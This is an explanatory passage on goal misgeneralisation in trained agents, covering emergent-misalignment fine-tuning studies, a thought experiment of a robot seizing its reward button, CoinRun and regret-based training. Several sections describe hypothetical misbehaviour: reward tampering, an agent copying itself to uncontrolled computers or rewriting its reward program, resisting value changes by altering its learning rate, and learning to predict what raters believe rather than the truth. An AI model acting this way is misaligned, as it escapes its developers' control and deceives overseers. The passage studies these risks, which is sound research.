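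Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule of a 32-billion-parameter model to look for different outcomes. They found no run that fitted the risky financial advice equally well and behaved substantially better on other questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code with two seeds each. Two models became significantly more harmful in both runs and three in only one. Even in those three, the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction. One Llama model, for example, lost 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

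These results don't rule out large differences elsewhere, because even a few plausible continuations can disagree sharply. Each BERT run learned essentially one of two rules, and which rule it learned determined whether it could handle swapped sentences. Training examples on which the rules give different answers would reduce the disagreement, just as a second example at x = 2 fixes both parameters of ax + bx². Larger and more varied data sets contain more such examples, which is consistent with the results for speech and for common words. But some rules will still give the same answers on all the training data, and every run may learn the same mistake from it, as the preference for long summaries shows.

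The studies described here repeated pretraining only for models of up to about 3 billion parameters. For larger models, they repeated only fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, starting each time from the same pretrained network. Experiments with BERT and reward models found that pretraining seeds leave lasting differences, so close agreement between fine-tuning runs of a very large model does not show that a second pretraining run would also agree closely.

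## What a trained agent expects from outcomes it has never tried

Knowing an agent's reward function may not be enough to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. The function assigns a number to every outcome, including outcomes that never occurred in training. But the agent's learned value estimates are hard to predict outside its training data, so the agent may not choose whatever earns the most reward.

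### The argument step by step

1. A trained agent chooses its actions by what it has learned, for example by its value estimates. The reward function only scores what the agent has already done, and training then adjusts the network.
2. Training ties the learned values to the reward only in situations that the agent has met, or that its network treats as similar.
3. In other situations, many values are compatible with the data. The architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure determine which of them the network returns.
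4. An outcome that the agent has never tried can therefore have a learned value far above or far below the reward it would bring.

If these steps hold, the reward function alone does not determine what the agent will do in a new situation. The agent's behaviour need not be random, though, and someone who also knows how it was trained might still predict it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states part of the argument formally in a lemma. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. If the goals differ substantially elsewhere, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one there. The lemma establishes that this can happen, but not how often.

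### A robot that could press its own reward button

A common thought experiment concerns an agent that could seize control of its own reward signal but has never done so. Suppose a robot puts away dishes, and a person presses a button that gives it a reward of 1 each time. The robot could reach the button itself and hold it down, which would bring a reward of 10. Its value estimate is

w₁ · (dishes put away) + w₂ · (button pressed) + w₃ · (robot's arm on the button)

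where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is false. In training, the first two brackets are always equal and the third is always 0. Training therefore makes w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, changes both by the same amount, and never changes w₃.

| Starting weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | Trained weights | Value of putting dishes away | Value of seizing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
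| (1, −1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5, −1) | 1 | −1.5 |
| (−1, 1, 2) | (−0.5, 1.5, 2) | 1 | 3.5 |

All three robots correctly estimate the reward for their normal work and underestimate the reward for seizing the button, but only the third would seize it. If someone had disconnected the button, the third robot's estimate of the reward for seizing it would be too high instead.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a human parallel in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. In his account, one learning process updates beliefs, and another adjusts desires in response to the rewards a person receives. Someone can believe that a drug would be extremely pleasant without craving it, because the craving develops only after they take it. Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, so the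 parallel is evidence that such an agent is possible but doesn't show that today's networks work this way.

An agent may also come to value an untried outcome after being rewarded for smaller steps toward it. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI in training sometimes breaks minor rules without getting caught and receives reward for the results. Its learned value for undetected rule-breaking rises until a serious violation that it has never tried also looks good. In this case, the training data push the extrapolation in a harmful direction.

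Researchers classify reward seizing in different ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats tampering with the reward as a possible case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits the training situations but later turns out to be wrong. Byrnes counts it as specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function itself. The classification affects the choice of remedy, because learning the reward function more accurately would reduce goal misgeneralisation but worsen specification gaming.

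### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In all of these levels, heading for the coin earns the same reward as heading for the right-hand end.

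The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. It had kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. The coin had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have. The result was consistent across several random seeds, so comparing training runs would probably not have revealed the problem.

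Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. These levels reward the two goals differently, so they provide evidence the original training set lacked.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value network, comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In another test, they let the agent pass through the end wall. The value estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the agent walked on through it in all 114 cases.

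The agent could act against its own value estimates because, under PPO, a separate policy network chooses the actions, and that network had learned to move right. Accurate value estimates would therefore not guarantee the intended behaviour in agents of this kind, because the policy network extrapolates separately.

Other tests produced similar failures. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another maze, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that they can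 achieve more often.

Saying that an agent pursues a goal is a claim about its behaviour, and one proposed test compares how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. On artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a path that led to the goal's former location, and about 7% to a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

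### How many deciding examples training needs

The 2% figure from CoinRun does not hold in general. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare examples may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it fails in all of those levels. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce this agent. If almost every level it encounters after training distinguishes the two goals, the same agent may lose almost all of the available return.

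The tests used three mazes with a simulated mouse. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training taught the mouse to go to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10% of levels to break the usual pattern. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, placing it elsewhere in about 1% of levels was enough to keep the mouse from learning to go to the dish instead.

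An alternative is to search for the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so a program that selects levels with high regret will show it more levels where the cheese is not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, under ideal training, an agent that nearly minimises its worst regret does nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

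Agents trained with each of the regret-based methods tested learned to find the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had it away from the corner. The most flexible method succeeded in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it required the best possible return in each level as an input. When this was estimated from the agent's past attempts instead, the method did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task.

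These methods also assume that the reward is right in the deciding levels, but it isn't always. Suppose people score 1,000 of a language model's answers and misjudge 20. A value network that responds to whether an answer is true will predict those 20 scores wrongly, while one that responds to whether the rater will believe it can predict all 1,000. The deciding examples then favour the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that developers cannot include such examples in training for questions that are too hard for people to evaluate.

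The robot with the button has the same problem in a more extreme form. If its designers let it practise where it can reach the button, it receives a reward of 10 for pressing it, so more experience would teach it to seize the button unless they also changed the reward.

### Predicting goals from the training history

An agent's training history may help predict what it will pursue, even if its reward function does not. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. The objects combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents learned to find a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to find one object and then another. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs,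 including pairs with an unfamiliar colour and unfamiliar shapes.

Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between two objects, but their preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs of objects to give each object a score for each agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

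The preferences also reflected earlier training, as a simplified version of the researchers' model illustrates. Suppose an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and training raises the value of the goal to 2 with the smallest possible change. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A blue cross is then already worth 1, so training on it next adds only 1 more, split equally, which leaves blue at 0.5 and cross at 1.5.

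| Training | Red | Blue | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent with two stages of training still values red, although red played no part in the second stage. It values blue less than an agent trained only on blue crosses does, because it already valued crosses. Brown and Young observed both effects. Training moves to the nearest solution, as in the model ax + bx², so the starting point affects the result.

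Their full model allows some features to gain value faster than others. It uses ten variables per agent and 57 settings shared by all agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. The researchers fitted the settings only to agents with one stage of training, but the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the first stage did worse, while one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order explained relatively little of the variation.

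This success has narrow limits. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training method and a single seed per agent, and most of their test objects shared features with the training objects. Their agents responded more to shape than to colour, but in the other study, the agent that had learned to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The results differed even though both studies used convolutional networks and PPO, so a rule about which features matter most in one experiment may fail in another.

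Language models bring preferences from an even longer training history. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in simple grid worlds. The agent succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but a key that served no purpose also influenced its route. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress in games.

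### Whether further learning corrects the error

The main objection to the argument is that wrong estimates do not last in an agent that keeps learning. An agent that overrates an untried outcome will try it, and the actual reward then corrects the estimate.

This is a strong objection for agents that learn while they act and can recover from their mistakes. It is weaker for a model whose weights stay fixed during use, because the correction has to wait for the next round of training. The correction also moves the estimate towards what the reward function gives, which may not match what the designers wanted. If each press of the button changes w₂ and w₃ by a tenth of the prediction error, and the button works, the third robot's first press raises its estimate from 3.5 to 4.8, and the robot becomes more likely to press it again.

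Some actions are irreversible, so a correction comes too late. An agent might copy itself to computers that its developers do not control, or rewrite the program that calculates its reward. After such a rewrite, the original reward function can no longer correct the agent. A single wrong estimate can therefore cause lasting harm, even if the agent learns quickly from ordinary mistakes.

Learning also fails to correct estimates for situations the agent avoids. The second robot values seizing the button at −1.5, so it never presses the button or discovers the reward of 10. Random exploration may not help. Suppose the robot picks one of four moves at random 10% of the time, and reaching the button takes ten particular moves it would not otherwise choose. The chance of making all ten in a row is 0.025¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand trillion.

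The second robot avoids the button because its value estimate for the button is low. An agent that understands its own training could also avoid an experience on purpose, because the experience would change what it values. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration." A sufficiently capable agent might instead block the change directly, for example by altering its own learning rate.

Byrnes expects agents with long-term goals to resist such changes by default, because an agent that stopped valuing a goal would stop working towards it. But Byrnes does not consider this inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their own desires as they get older. Resistance could help by keeping a robot from becoming attached to its reward button, but it could also do harm by keeping designers from correcting a bad goal.

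Designers deciding whether to limit an agent's learning face a similar trade-off. If they let learning continue, the agent's values will increasingly match the reward function, including its flaws. If they stop it, they have to rely on how the agent's existing values extend to situations and ideas it has not yet met. Byrnes considers stopping all value changes at a fixed time too crude, but offers no general solution.

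### Agents that plan with a model of their reward

Another objection is that an agent may not need extrapolated values. An agent with an accurate model of the world and of its own reward could work out that pressing the button brings a reward of 10 without ever having pressed it. If it then chose the plan with the highest predicted reward, it would seize the button. In that case, the reward function would be a good guide to its behaviour.

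This requires the agent to accurately predict the reward for an untried outcome. A prediction from a network fitted to past rewards is itself an extrapolation and can be wrong in the same ways as a value estimate. The agent would need another source of information, such as the program that calculates the reward or a reliable description of it. A language model might find such a description in text.

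The agent must also plan far enough ahead. Many planners look a limited number of steps ahead and use a learned value for everything after that. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward, about 90% of the return comes after the first ten steps, so a ten-step planner still relies mostly on its learned value. KataGo could lose games for this reason, even though it searches with the exact rules of Go.

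Finally, the agent must rank its plans by predicted reward. An agent can know that a plan would bring a large reward without valuing the plan highly, like the person who avoids an addictive drug. The second robot could correctly predict a reward of 10 and still rate the plan at −1.5, because its value estimate takes the dishes, the button and its arm as inputs, but not the predicted reward. If designers instead build an agent that ranks complete plans by an accurate prediction of reward, the fact that it has never seized the button is little reason to expect that it won't.
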